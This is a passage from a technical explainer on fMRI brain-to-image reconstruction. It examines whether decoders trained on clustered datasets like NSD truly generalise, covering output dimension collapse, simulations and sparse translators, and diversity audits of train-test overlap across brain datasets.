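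The shapes test both whether the translator can predict features unlike any in its training data and whether the generator can draw a plain shape from the right features. The critics found that the text-guided generators often failed to reproduce an image even from its true features, so some of the failure on shapes must come from the generator. The 50 test photographs are a better test of unfamiliar categories, because they come from the same source as the training photographs.

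A complete experiment would test familiar and unfamiliar categories in each dataset, giving four conditions. The original comparison covers only familiar categories in NSD and unfamiliar categories in Deeprecon, so it can't separate the effect of the categories from that of other differences between the datasets. Shirakawa and colleagues added a third condition, unfamiliar categories in NSD, by removing whole categories from the training data and then testing on them. They compared the results with those from an equally large training set that kept the categories, so the scanner, person, image source and amount of data were the same. This is much stronger evidence about overlap than the original comparison, although it concerns the translator's predicted features, not finished pictures.

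They also searched for the training photographs most similar to each test photograph, and found close matches in NSD but not in Deeprecon. Their simulation, described earlier, shows that a lack of variety can cause this kind of failure even when data are plentiful. Finally, they fed StableDiffusionReconstruction scrambled brain data to see whether the method could produce convincing pictures with no information about the image.

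### How far the thesis extends beyond two systems

Shirakawa and colleagues warn that any method tested only on NSD, including MindEye and MindEye2, could have the same problem. They suggest that neural-network translators may be even more prone to it than linear ones, since a more flexible model can fit the training categories more closely. They did not run either MindEye system, so their warning about them is a prediction.

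The retrieval scores that the MindEye team reported allow a rough check of the classification account. In the test with 300 candidates, by the same arithmetic as before, a pure classifier would score about 13% with 40 categories and about 27% with 80. Brain-Diffuser, one of the systems that the critics tested, scored 21.1%, which fits the classification account, but MindEye's 93.6% does not. Brain-Diffuser's score is not conclusive, because a system that recovered a little noisy detail from every scan could score the same.

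Shirakawa and colleagues themselves cite a 2008 retrieval result as an example of successful generalisation. Kay and colleagues built a model that predicted each voxel's response from an image's features, and used it to identify new photographs from a set of 1,000 candidates. If that counts as decoding novel content, MindEye's retrieval result deserves similar credit. The critics could reply that MindEye's candidates all belong to familiar kinds of scene, but they would then have to ask how novel the 2008 photographs were.

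The thesis is therefore best supported for the early text-guided methods. For later systems, only the subtler version discussed earlier is defensible, namely that the translator combines many familiar attributes. That claim is weaker than "classification and hallucination", but it is still a serious objection to calling the results zero-shot reconstruction.

The group has continued to examine other teams' work. In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues reanalysed a study by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima that had claimed a major advance. Nishimoto was also one of the two developers of StableDiffusionReconstruction.

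### What the critics accept about NSD

Shirakawa and colleagues call NSD valuable to neuroscience, welcome the trend toward large shared datasets, and write that NSD's limited variety does not reduce its overall importance. They criticize the standard split and the conclusions researchers draw from it. They recommend checking for test pictures that closely resemble training pictures and, where necessary, dividing the photographs differently. They also hope that methods for translating one person's brain activity into another's will let researchers combine datasets, increasing the variety of images without scanning one person for hundreds of hours.

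They also accept much of the case for natural photographs, which they consider crucial for training because human brains develop among natural scenes. But people can also see a red square, so a system meant to reconstruct whatever a person sees should be able to reconstruct one. They compare the use of such simple images to research on infants, in which psychologists often choose simple stimuli because the results are easier to interpret. A square on a blank background gives a system very few of the cues that tend to occur together in a photograph of a kitchen.

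They describe the text-guided methods as a potentially promising direction, and point out that most brain decoding research consists of classification and has still taught neuroscientists a great deal. A picture generated from decoded meaning could help someone communicate even if its details were invented. They would call such a picture a visualisation of semantic information, and keep the word "reconstruction" for images that reproduce what the person saw.

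## How clustered training data limit what a decoder can produce

The critics' claim that predicted features stay close to those of the training categories rests partly on algebra. A translator fitted by ridge regression can only produce weighted sums of the features in its training set, whatever the new brain scan contains. If the training photographs vary in only a few ways, the predictions can vary only in those ways. This confinement of predictions to the limited subspace spanned by the training outputs is called output dimension collapse.

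The algebra is exact for ridge regression, but it does not show how much a real system loses. Simulations and measurements on Deeprecon give some idea of the loss and suggest two separate causes: training photographs that fall into a few clusters, and training sets that are too small.

### Why every prediction is a mixture of training examples

Suppose there are *n* training photographs with *d* latent features each, so that the scans *X* and the features *Y* both have *n* rows. As before, ridge regression finds the weights *W* that minimise

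‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

At the minimum, the derivative of this sum with respect to *W* is zero:

−2*X*<sup>⊤</sup>(*Y* − *XW*) + 2λ*W* = 0

Collecting the terms that contain *W* gives the solution

*W* = (*X*<sup>⊤</sup>*X* + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>*X*<sup>⊤</sup>*Y*

Here *X*<sup>⊤</sup> is *X* with its rows and columns swapped, *I* is the identity matrix (the matrix version of the number 1), and the exponent −1 marks a matrix inverse, which plays the role of division. For a new scan **x**, the translator predicts *W*<sup>⊤</sup>**x**, or

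**ŷ** = *Y*<sup>⊤</sup>*X*(*X*<sup>⊤</sup>*X* + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>**x**

Everything to the right of *Y*<sup>⊤</sup> multiplies out to a list of *n* numbers, one for each training photograph. If **m** stands for that list, then

**ŷ** = *Y*<sup>⊤</sup>**m** = *m*<sub>1</sub>**y**<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>**y**<sub>2</sub> + … + *m*<sub>n</sub>**y**<sub>n</sub>

where **y**<sub>i</sub> holds the features of the *i*th training photograph. The number *m*<sub>i</sub> depends on how closely the new scan resembles the *i*th training scan, after allowing for resemblances among the training scans themselves. The new scan therefore affects only the proportions of the mixture.

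Those proportions can be negative or greater than one, so the translator is not limited to averages of its training examples. With 8,859 training photographs, an NSD participant's predictions could vary in up to 8,859 independent directions. This would allow far more detail than 40 category labels, so the algebra alone does not reduce the translator to a classifier.

*Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) points out that the subspace depends only on the features of the training photographs. It stays the same if researchers switch from fMRI to another recording method, scan a different person, or ask the participant to imagine a picture instead of looking at one. The paper also proves the result for two related methods, partial least squares and kernel regression. Kernel regression can capture curved relationships between voxels and features, but it too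 uses the scan only to set the proportions of the mixture.

Many systems subtract the average training features, **ȳ**, before fitting the translator and add them back afterwards. With this step, called centring, the prediction becomes

**ŷ** = **ȳ** + Σ<sub>i</sub> *m*<sub>i</sub>(**y**<sub>i</sub> − **ȳ**)

A centred translator's possible predictions form a flat surface that passes through the average of the training features instead of through zero. This surface has at most *n* − 1 dimensions, because the *n* training photographs' differences from the average add up to zero. If two training photographs have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), an uncentred translator can predict any point in the plane, but a centred one can predict only points on the straight line through those two. With thousands of photographs, losing one dimension hardly matters.

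### An error that better brain data cannot remove

Suppose that features have three dimensions and that every training photograph has a zero in the third. The training features might be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The participant then looks at a picture whose true features are (0.6, 0, 0.8). Every mixture of the training features has a zero in the third place, with or without centring, so the best possible prediction is (0.6, 0, 0). This leaves a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64, which even a perfect scanner could not reduce.

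A real translator would do worse because of noise. If it predicted (0.5, 0.2, 0), the squared error would be 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.69. Otsuka and colleagues split such an error into two parts:

‖**ŷ** − **y**‖² = ‖**ŷ** − **ŷ**<sub>opt</sub>‖² + ‖**ŷ**<sub>opt</sub> − **y**‖²

where **y** holds the true features and **ŷ**<sub>opt</sub> is the point in the subspace closest to them. The first part, the within-subspace error, is 0.05 in this example, and cleaner scans could reduce it. The second part, the out-of-subspace error, is the remaining 0.64. To reduce that, researchers would have to change the training photographs, the features or the kind of translator. The two parts add up exactly, by Pythagoras's theorem, because the shortest line from the true features to the subspace meets it at a right angle.

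The same example shows how a collapsed translator can behave like a classifier. Suppose the first dimension stands for "horse" and the third for "stripes", and no training photograph contained stripes. If the new picture is a zebra, the best prediction, (0.6, 0, 0), points in the same direction as the training photograph (1, 0, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1. Its similarity to the zebra's true features is only 0.6. The translator would output the features of an ordinary horse, and a diffusion model would draw one.

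### Simulations with clustered features

Real features are seldom exactly zero in any dimension, so Shirakawa and colleagues used simulations to study what happens when training features are merely clustered. In one simulation, they drew 512-dimensional features from two clusters. A "teacher" model converted these into artificial brain data with a linear rule and added noise. A "student" model was then fitted by ridge regression to recover the features from the brain data. When the student was tested on features scattered much more widely than those in training, its predictions still fell near the two training clusters.

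The simulation described earlier used 500,000 training samples, and the translator did as well on new clusters as on familiar ones only after training on many clusters. For each test item, the team checked whether the predicted features were closest to the centre of the item's own cluster or that of a training cluster. With few training clusters, accuracy on new clusters was 0%, which is worse than guessing. A guess among three clusters, for example, would be right a third of the time.

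The translator failed for a statistical reason. When training features vary little in some direction, noise masks that variation, and the translator learns to almost ignore the direction. The exact algebraic limit cannot explain this failure, because the half a million training features varied a little in every direction around their cluster centres. They therefore span the whole feature space, and some mixture of them could produce any prediction.

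A single direction is enough to show the effect. Let the training features have variance *v* in that direction, and let the brain signal equal the feature plus noise of variance *s*. Even with unlimited training data, the linear prediction with the smallest average error is the signal multiplied by

*v* / (*v* + *s*)

If *v* is nine times *s*, the multiplier is 0.9, and the translator recovers most of the feature. If *v* is a tenth of *s*, the multiplier is about 0.09, and the translator pulls a new item that lies far out in that direction almost all the way back to the average. Adding new clusters would help because their centres add variance in new directions, but more scans of the same clusters would not, because the number of samples does not appear in the formula. Shirakawa and colleagues also improved generalisation by spreading out the items within each cluster while keeping the number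 of clusters fixed, as the formula would predict.

### How much diversity is enough

If a translator needed training examples near every point in feature space, the number required would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even a coarse grid that divides each dimension into "low" and "high" has about a million cells in 20 dimensions and more than 10<sup>15</sup> in 50.

A translator that can combine directions needs far fewer clusters. To learn how brain activity relates to each of 20 directions, it needs examples that vary in all 20. It can then predict combinations that never occurred in training. The number of clusters it needs should grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

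Shirakawa and colleagues tested the two possibilities by simulating feature spaces of different sizes and measuring how many training clusters were needed for accuracy on new clusters to pass 50%. This number grew roughly linearly with the number of dimensions. A further simulation with only two dimensions shows why. The training clusters lay along both axes, and the translator correctly predicted items in places with no training data.

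Linear growth is encouraging for anyone planning a dataset, because exponential growth would not be practical. But we can't use this result to calculate how many categories a real dataset needs, because the slope of the line depended on how much the items varied within each cluster, and the relevant dimension of CLIP or VGG19 features is hard to determine when many of the features vary together. Real data may also be easier or harder to decode than the simulated data. The simulated clusters had centres in random directions, whereas real categories share parts, so a zebra may be easier to predict from horses and striped shirts than a random cluster would be from other random clusters. However, the simulated brain data followed the same linear rule everywhere, and real brain responses may not, which could make prediction harder.

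Fifty per cent is also a lenient threshold for reconstruction, because an item counts as correct if its predicted features are closest to the right cluster centre. This shows only that the translator recovered the category. NSD, with about 40 clusters, might therefore need more variety for reconstruction than this test suggests.

### Too few photographs cause collapse without clusters

Collapse can also occur without clustering. A translator trained on *n* photographs can predict in at most *n* dimensions, however varied the photographs are. Otsuka and colleagues call the ratio of training photographs to features, *n*/*d*, the data scale. When it is below 1, the predictions cannot cover every direction in the feature space.

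The data scale is very small in practice, and repeated viewings of the same photographs do not raise it. iCNN uses about a million VGG19 features, so Deeprecon's 1,200 training photographs give a data scale of about 0.001. NSD is larger, with 8,859 training photographs, but MindEye predicts the full set of 257 × 768 = 197,376 CLIP image features, so the data scale is still only about 0.04.

If the features varied independently, the subspace would capture a share *n*/*d* of the variation in a new photograph, or about 0.1% for Deeprecon. Real features are highly correlated, so the actual share is much larger and has to be measured.

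To measure this, the team took the iCNN pipeline and replaced its usual translator with ridge regression. They computed the best possible prediction for each test image and turned it into a picture with Deep Image Prior, an untrained network that favours image-like structure but has not learned what objects look like. They did this with 1,200, 600, 300 and 150 training photographs, keeping all 150 training categories each time by taking eight, four, two or one photographs from each.

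The out-of-subspace error grew at each reduction, and the pictures became visibly worse. Pictures made from the true features were nearly perfect, so the generator did not cause the decline. This part of the experiment used no brain data, so these poor pictures are the best, in terms of feature error, that a ridge translator could produce with a perfect scanner.

None of Deeprecon's test categories appear in training, so unfamiliar categories might have caused some of the loss. As a control, the team replaced the photographs from 50 randomly chosen training categories with eight photographs from each of the 50 test categories. The out-of-subspace error remained large, and it followed the same trend as before when the training set shrank.

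This control strengthens the rival explanation for the earlier comparison, that text-guided methods did well on NSD but badly on Deeprecon because Deeprecon was too small for them. The control used VGG19 features, so it does not prove this for the text-guided methods. However, the team also ran Brain-Diffuser on Deeprecon and found that an even larger share of its error lay outside the subspace. When they gave its generator the best possible features, the pictures were photorealistic but still differed from the originals. Brain-Diffuser might have struggled on Deeprecon even if the categories had been familiar.

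### How much of the real error is unavoidable

Using all 1,200 training photographs, the team next compared the best possible predictions with those a ridge translator made from real scans. The out-of-subspace error averaged 70% of the total error for natural photographs and 40% for artificial shapes. These figures come from one participant, and the other two gave similar results.

Because 70% of the error on natural photographs lay outside the subspace, improving the scans or the fit could remove at most 30% of it. The lower share for shapes is more surprising, since a coloured square looks less like the training photographs than any test photograph does. More than half of the error on shapes lay inside the subspace, where a ridge translator could in principle have done better, so output dimension collapse in the strict sense only partly explains the failures on shapes. Shrinkage like that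 seen in the simulations also produces error within the subspace and may account for some of the rest.

The team also reports that the images farthest from the subspace had the largest total errors. Some of this correlation is built in, because the distance from the subspace is part of the total error, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears. With smaller training sets, the real predictions came closer to the best possible ones, so a translator can appear to be near its limit because that limit is poor.

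### Checking a set of photographs before scanning anyone

The best possible prediction has a formula of its own:

**ŷ**<sub>opt</sub> = *Y*<sup>⊤</sup>(*YY*<sup>⊤</sup>)<sup>†</sup>*Y***y**

The symbol † marks a pseudo-inverse, which can replace an inverse even when some training photographs are redundant. The formula does not contain *X* or **x**, so researchers can calculate the out-of-subspace error from the training and test photographs alone, before any scanning.

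Researchers first extract the features of every photograph and put them on a common scale, using the averages and spreads of the training set. They then build a table of similarities between all pairs of training photographs. For 1,200 photographs, this table has 1,200 rows and columns even if each photograph has a million features, so an ordinary computer can handle it. Finally, they compare each test photograph with the training photographs and use the table to find the closest mixture of training photographs. The remaining distance is the error that no ridge translator could avoid. If it is large, they can add or swap photographs and recalculate the error.

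This diagnostic is much better suited to problems caused by small samples than to those caused by clustering, although Otsuka and colleagues recommend it for both. In the simulation with 500,000 samples, the training features spanned the whole space, so the diagnostic would have given an error of zero for a translator that never identified a new cluster. The best possible prediction can use tiny variations in the training features that a real translator loses in the noise. A large error is therefore a reliable warning, but a small one does not mean that the photographs are varied enough.

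The diagnostic is also limited because it measures error in the predicted features rather than in the generated images. The prediction with the smallest feature error may not produce the most accurate image, and a generator may still produce a good likeness from somewhat inaccurate features.

### Translators that use different voxels for each feature

The proof holds only if the translator predicts every feature from the same voxels. If it selects a different set of voxels for each feature, each feature gets its own list **m**, and the predictions no longer have to be mixtures of whole training photographs. Researchers call such a translator sparse because most of its weights are zero. Miyawaki and colleagues used one for their grid of squares, and Shen and colleagues used one in iCNN.

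A screen with three patches (left, right and bottom) shows how a sparse translator can help. Each of three voxels responds to a different patch. With 1 for lit and 0 for dark, the training images are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), so in each the third number is the sum of the first two. The test image, (1, 0, 0), has only the left patch lit. A ridge translator's predictions must follow the rule that held in training, so the best it can produce is (0.67, −0.33, 0.33). A sparse translator that matches each patch to its own voxel predicts (1, 0, 0) exactly.

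Sparsity does not help with content that is missing from the training set altogether. If the bottom patch had been dark in every training image, neither translator could have learned how the brain responds when that patch is lit. In the zebra example, a sparse translator would also have predicted a horse. A sparse translator can recombine familiar parts in new ways, as a compositional representation requires, but only if those parts vary in the training set.

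Otsuka and colleagues worked out when selecting voxels should reduce error. In their model, each feature depends on a small share of the voxels. The translator keeps a share *k* of all voxels, and these include a share *h* of the relevant ones, called the hit rate. It then fits ridge regression to the voxels it kept. With a data scale of γ and noise of variance σ², the average squared error per feature is approximately

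*R* = *E* × {1 + [*B* + √(*B*² + 4ρ²τ²)] / 2ρ}

where *E* = 1 − *h* + σ², τ² = *h*/*E*, ρ = *k*/γ and *B* = τ²(ρ − 1) − ρ. *E* is the variation that the chosen voxels cannot explain, either because it is noise or because the translator missed a relevant voxel. The useful part of each feature has a variance of 1.

With a data scale of 0.2 and very little noise (σ = 0.1), the formula gives an error of about 0.81 if the translator uses every voxel. If it keeps 5% of the voxels and these include 99% of the relevant ones, the error drops to about 0.03. If it picks 5% at random, the error is about 1.00, hardly better than always predicting the average. The benefit comes from finding the relevant voxels, which is easier when each feature depends on fewer of them.

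Real scans are much noisier. The team estimated from repeated viewings of the same pictures in Deeprecon that the noise in a single response is more than five times as large as the variation caused by the pictures. With σ = 5, the formula gives 25.99 for the translator that uses every voxel and 25.87 for the nearly perfect selection. Unpredictable noise accounts for 25 of each figure. The model only loosely matches a real experiment, because it adds noise to the features, whereas in fMRI the features are known exactly and the scans are noisy.

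On Deeprecon, a simple sparse translator that kept the voxels most strongly correlated with each feature predicted VGG19 features with only slightly lower error than ridge regression. It had no advantage in predicting CLIP features. This is probably because many VGG19 features represent small parts of an image, as many visual neurons do, while CLIP spreads information about an image across many features.

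Kamitani Lab announced in *"Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse" published in TMLR* (2026) that the paper clarifies why unseen images can be reconstructed from few brain–image pairs, and gave sparse mappings as the reason. The theory supports this for data with low noise and a very sparse mapping. On existing scans the gain is modest, and according to the paper, further progress will need cleaner recordings and more brain-like features. Sparsity is also unlikely to be the only reason iCNN produced recognisable pictures on Deeprecon, because the paper credits their quality partly to improvements in the generator.

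### Neural-network translators

The proof does not directly cover MindEye, MindEye2 and Brain-IT, because they do not use plain ridge regression. Shirakawa and colleagues suspect that flexible networks are more prone to collapse, but offer no proof. Otsuka and colleagues note that extremely wide networks, whose weights barely change during training, behave like kernel regression and so must collapse. Practical networks often learn in other ways, and Otsuka and colleagues leave open whether networks in general must collapse.

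In one common design, the last layer of the network is linear, with separate weights for each output, and training minimises squared error plus weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the one in ridge regression. If a direction in feature space is at right angles to all the training outputs, the correct output in that direction is zero for every training scan. Any other output there adds to the error, and the weights that produce it add to the penalty. Setting those weights to zero lowers the total without changing the output in any other direction. A fully trained network therefore produces nothing in that direction for any scan, including a new one, no matter how complicated its earlier layers are.

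The argument fails if the last layer reuses the same weights for every patch of the picture, because training then can't adjust each output separately. It also doesn't apply directly to systems trained with other objectives, such as the contrastive objective MindEye uses for retrieval. A network whose outputs stay inside the subspace can still tell similar photographs apart, so MindEye's high retrieval scores are compatible with collapse as long as the candidates differ in directions that the training photographs cover.

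Research on networks outside neuroscience suggests that the collapse may extend to a network's internal layers. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, trained networks to predict robot movements, driving actions and people's ages. By the end of training, the activity in the layer before the output had shrunk to about as many dimensions as there were numbers to predict. This happened only with weight decay, though a small amount was enough. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern in several earlier layers. They also found that when the training targets vary in fewer dimensions than they have numbers, the network learns that smaller number of dimensions.

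Rangamani and Unal regard this as a sign that the network has learned a solution that generalises. That is reasonable when new targets come from the same source as the training targets, as they did in those experiments. For a translator trained on a few clusters, the same compression could discard the information needed for an unfamiliar picture. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that networks generalised poorly even on ordinary test data when their internal features had fewer dimensions than the targets. The real-world tasks in the 2024 and 2026 papers had between one and four outputs, whereas a translator may have hundreds of thousands, so the strength of the effect in brain decoding remains uncertain.

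## How close are the test images to the training images?

Output dimension collapse is most harmful when a test picture is unlike anything in the training set. A translator that can only mix training features loses much less when the test picture closely resembles some of the training pictures. Researchers can check how close the two sets are without scanning anyone by running a diversity audit, which measures how varied a stimulus set is and how close each test item is to its nearest training items.

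An audit of NSD found training photographs that resembled the test photographs in subject and often in layout. Exact copies became a problem when researchers merged NSD with other datasets.

### How a diversity audit works

An auditor first chooses an embedding, such as CLIP features, which turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. The choice determines which resemblances the audit can detect. A close-up of a giraffe's face and a distant herd of giraffes may have similar captions, and so similar text features, but few similar pixels. An auditor who uses only text features will miss the resemblance between two pictures that share a layout but show different things.

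The next step is to find each test item's nearest training items. If **t** holds the features of a test item and **y**<sub>i</sub> those of the *i*th training item, the distance to the nearest one is

*d*(**t**) = min<sub>i</sub> [1 − cos(**t**, **y**<sub>i</sub>)]

where cos is the cosine similarity. A distance of 0.2 may be small in one embedding and large in another, so the auditor needs a baseline. A natural choice is the distance from each training item to its own nearest neighbour within the training set. If many test items lie much closer to the training set than that, copies have probably ended up on both sides of the split. If the distances are about the same, the test set is an ordinary sample from the same source. An average can hide a small group of copies among hundreds of ordinary items, so it is better to look at the whole range of distances.

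This baseline can't reveal a lack of diversity. If a collection contained only images of giraffes, the test and training distances would still match perfectly. An auditor would have to compare the collection with images from elsewhere to notice that something was missing.

Clustering the whole set shows which kinds of picture it contains and whether the test items fall into the same groups as the training items. But some common methods, such as k-means, return however many clusters the user asks for. Clustering can also miss near-duplicates. In the film clips from the 2011 study mentioned earlier, many test frames are nearly identical to training frames. Yet a preliminary analysis by Shirakawa and colleagues found no unusual clustering in the clips' motion-energy features, which describe patterns of movement. A set of clips can cover many kinds of scene and still have the same scenes in both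 the training and test sets. The 2011 study used its clips to test retrieval, but the overlap could also mislead anyone who trained a reconstruction system on them.

The auditor should then look at some of the closest pairs, because a person can see at once what the distance alone doesn't show, such as whether two similar pictures show the same bus or two different red buses. Choosing the most striking pairs could mislead readers, so it is fairer to draw pairs at random from several ranges of distance.

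Finally, researchers can remove the training items that are too close to a test item, or split the data into training and test sets differently. Removing items makes the training set smaller, so a lower score may come partly from less data. To rule this out, researchers can remove the same number of items at random and compare the scores. Audits of text, 3D and molecular benchmarks follow much the same steps.

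### What the map of NSD shows

Shirakawa and colleagues examined the photographs viewed by the first NSD participant, using the CLIP text features that the text-guided methods predict. They plotted these features with UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which draws high-dimensional data on a flat map while keeping neighbours together.

UMAP first finds each photograph's nearest neighbours in the full feature space. It then gives the link from photograph *i* to its neighbour *j* a strength of

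exp[−(*d*<sub>ij</sub> − ρ<sub>i</sub>) / σ<sub>i</sub>]

where *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between them, ρ<sub>i</sub> is the distance from *i* to its closest neighbour, and σ<sub>i</sub> adjusts for how crowded that part of the space is. Finally, it arranges the points so that strongly linked photographs sit close together and unlinked ones sit apart.

The result was the map described earlier, with training and test photographs mixed together in about 40 clusters. The team mapped both sets together, so test photographs unlike anything in training could have formed their own clusters. Deeprecon's training and test photographs overlapped less when the team mapped them.

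A UMAP plot can make clusters look more distinct than they are. In the formula, the link to the closest neighbour always has a strength of exp(0) = 1, whether that neighbour is almost identical or quite different. UMAP therefore evens out differences in density, and the width of a gap on the plot doesn't reliably show how different two groups are. Flattening the data also loses some of its connections. A photograph of a dog on a surfboard belongs near both the dogs and the surfers, but a flat plot may have room for it beside only one of them.

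The team used the settings that UMAP's official guide recommends for clustering, which pack neighbouring points tightly together. The default settings gave a similar structure, so the tight packing did not create the clusters. But both settings use the same formula for the links, so the gaps may still be less empty than they look. A better check would look for clusters in the original features and compare the result with an equally large sample from a more varied source.

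The number 40 is also less informative than it seems, because the team chose it by looking at the map and because two collections with the same number of clusters can differ greatly in variety. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026), a study of brain decoding across several fMRI datasets, also sorted its validation pictures into 40 clusters, but those pictures came from several sources and included people, landscapes, vehicles and buildings.

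The map supports the conclusion that most of NSD's photographs fall into a few dozen groups, each with a common subject. Shirakawa and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the photographs' variety is limited to around 40 semantic concepts. But a label such as "tennis" leaves out how the pictures in a group differ, and MindEye's retrieval results indicate that a translator can detect some differences between photographs of the same subject.

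### The nearest training photographs

Captions give little information about where things are in a picture, so Shirakawa and colleagues also used DreamSim to compare the photographs. DreamSim is a measure of visual similarity trained on people's judgements of which of two pictures looks more like a third. For each NSD test photograph, they found the five most similar training photographs. In the examples they published, these closely matched the test photograph in subject, overall layout and composition.

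Photographs of the same subject often have similar layouts and colours. A photograph of an aeroplane in flight usually has a long horizontal shape against a blue or grey sky, and a photograph of a tennis match often has one player on a green or brown court. A system that recovered only the category "aeroplane" and drew a typical example would get some of the layout and colour right. This weakens the argument that better scores for layout and colour must reflect information beyond the category. This similarity matters less for subjects such as kitchens, which can look very different between photographs.

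For Deeprecon, even the closest training photographs differed substantially from the test photographs. Part of this contrast is due to the size of the training sets, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match by chance. If photographs were spread evenly over *D* dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest of *n* photographs would shrink in proportion to

*n*<sup>−1/*D*</sup>

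The first NSD participant has 8,859 training photographs and a Deeprecon participant has 1,200. If the photographs vary along ten dimensions, this difference alone would bring the nearest training photograph about 18% closer to a test image in NSD. With five dimensions, it would be about 33% closer. A fairer comparison would repeat the search with 1,200 NSD training photographs chosen at random.

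Size is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, since Deeprecon's designers chose test categories that were absent from training. But Shirakawa and colleagues compared the datasets using example pictures and did not summarize the distances, so we don't know how much closer NSD's test images are to its training images than Deeprecon's are.

### Copies that appear when datasets are merged

Researchers increasingly train models on several brain datasets at once, and many of those datasets take their pictures from the same few collections. A photograph in one dataset's test set may therefore be in another's training set.

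*The Pictorial Cortex* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined NSD with three other datasets to reconstruct what people saw without training on those people's scans. One of the three was BOLD5000, in which four people viewed 4,916 pictures, including 2,000 from COCO. Some of the COCO pictures were also NSD test images. If they had stayed in the training set, the system would have trained on some of the pictures it was tested on, paired with other people's brain responses.

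When a test picture's features are in the training set, a ridge translator has no out-of-subspace error for that picture. The translator still has to find the right mixture of training features from a noisy scan, but the test no longer shows whether it could have handled a picture missing from its training set.

Huo and colleagues moved all the shared pictures to the test set, which left 3,923 images for training and 1,331 for testing, compared with 4,803 and 113 in the original split. The new figures add up to more than the number of distinct pictures in BOLD5000, so they probably include some repeated presentations. This means we can't work out how many pictures were shared by comparing the two splits.

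MOSAIC had the same problem with eight datasets, including NSD, BOLD5000, THINGS and Deeprecon. Lahner and colleagues first compared filenames and found 2,829 pictures and clips that appeared in more than one dataset. Of these, 1,032 were in the training set of one dataset and the test set of another. The team kept each one in whichever set had more brain recordings for it, or in the test set if there was a tie. This removed 1,008 items from the training set and 24 from the test set.

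Comparing filenames misses nearly identical pictures and copies with different names. The team therefore also compared DreamSim features and removed every training item whose cosine similarity to a test item was above 0.8196. They took this threshold from the first and last frames of video clips. The clips contain no cuts, so the two frames usually show the same scene from a slightly different angle or with the objects in different places.

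The second filter removed 1,186 training items because they were too close to 622 test items. After both filters, MOSAIC had 144,360 natural images and clips for training and 18,145 for testing, plus 334 artificial test images.

The DreamSim filter removed less than 1% of the training set. Even if all the removed items had come from NSD, they would be under 2% of the 69,566 training photographs that its eight participants viewed. By this standard, few of NSD's training photographs are near-duplicates of test images. The overlap that Shirakawa and colleagues saw on their map involves far more photographs, most of which share a subject with test images but show a different scene.

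Lahner and colleagues let the training and test sets share categories, and describe their rule as a compromise between separating categories and separating only individual images. For one of the eight datasets, a set of short videos of human actions, they put three clips of each of 180 actions in a person's training set and one in the test set, so every action in the test set also appears in training. For another, the Natural Object Dataset, they tested on the 20% of photographs that differed most from the others the same person had viewed, which makes the test harder than a random split would.

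The filter may also miss some overlap between videos because the team averaged each video's features over its frames. Two clips that share one moment but otherwise differ could have quite different averages.

A generative model can also create overlap by producing test images from the average features of the training categories. Shirakawa and colleagues point to a study by Dado and colleagues, who reconstructed such images from recordings of a macaque's neurons. A collapsed translator is especially likely to do well on this kind of test, because its predictions tend to fall near those averages anyway. Dado and colleagues addressed the potential bias by dividing the images differently.

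### How much of the visual world the datasets cover

To find kinds of picture that are missing from both the training and test sets, researchers need to compare those sets with a much broader collection. One such collection is LAION-natural, the 120 million photographs in the CCN talk described earlier. Johannes Roth and Martin Hebart built it by filtering LAION-2B, an open collection of captioned web images, and used CLIP features to find the gaps in existing brain datasets.

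Roth and Hebart found that the diversity of the image pool mattered more than the method of choosing images from it. This fits the MOSAIC team's finding that random selection worked well for natural photographs. It also means that clever selection from COCO could not fully make up for COCO's limited diversity.

The gaps depend on how each collection was built. Lahner, Luo and colleagues write in *CONFORM* that COCO's 80 object categories leave gaps in many regions of natural image space, but they cite Roth and Hebart for this, so it isn't separate evidence. THINGS, another collection used in brain research, starts from a list of nameable objects. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (2025) describes THINGS as a broad and systematic sample of object concepts nameable in American English, and contrasts it with large collections in which a few categories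 are heavily overrepresented.

The earlier fMRI dataset based on THINGS covers 720 of these concepts, nine times the number of labels in COCO. But Lahner and colleagues point out that its pictures show single cropped objects with little context. A translator trained on them would have examples of many more kinds of objects than one trained on NSD, but few examples of how objects are arranged in a scene.

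THINGS also shows that a varied dataset can have train-test overlap. According to the MOSAIC team's summary, the fMRI version has 8,640 training photographs of 720 concepts, an average of 12 per concept, and 100 test photographs from the same concepts.

ImageNet, the source of Deeprecon's photographs, has different weaknesses. Computer vision researchers have long suspected that its pictures are stereotypical and overly simple examples of their categories, and *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) supports this suspicion. ImageNet's categories are also unevenly chosen. According to *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models of human vision*, the commonly used version has 1,000 categories, including 120 dog breeds but none for humans. The omission is strange for vision research, since several regions of the human visual system respond strongly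 to faces and bodies.

The dog breeds also show that images with different labels can have similar content. If researchers put one breed in the test set and the other 119 in the training set, the two sets would share no categories, but both would contain dogs. It was therefore worth using DreamSim to compare Deeprecon's training and test images, even though the dataset's designers had already separated the categories.

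Coverage measurements miss differences that their features don't capture. CLIP learned from captions, so it may barely distinguish pictures that differ in ways people rarely write about, such as the exact arrangement of leaves on the ground. A dataset could lack this kind of variety and still appear to cover natural photographs well.

### Overlap through pretraining

A comparison of the test and training photographs also misses any overlap with the data used to pretrain CLIP or the diffusion model. For example, the tutorial *Naturalistic stimulus reconstruction from fMRI* trains a translator on NSD to predict features from an open version of CLIP, which was trained on LAION-2B. Ramos and colleagues found copies of COCO test images in a smaller LAION collection, so LAION-2B probably contains some of NSD's photographs too.

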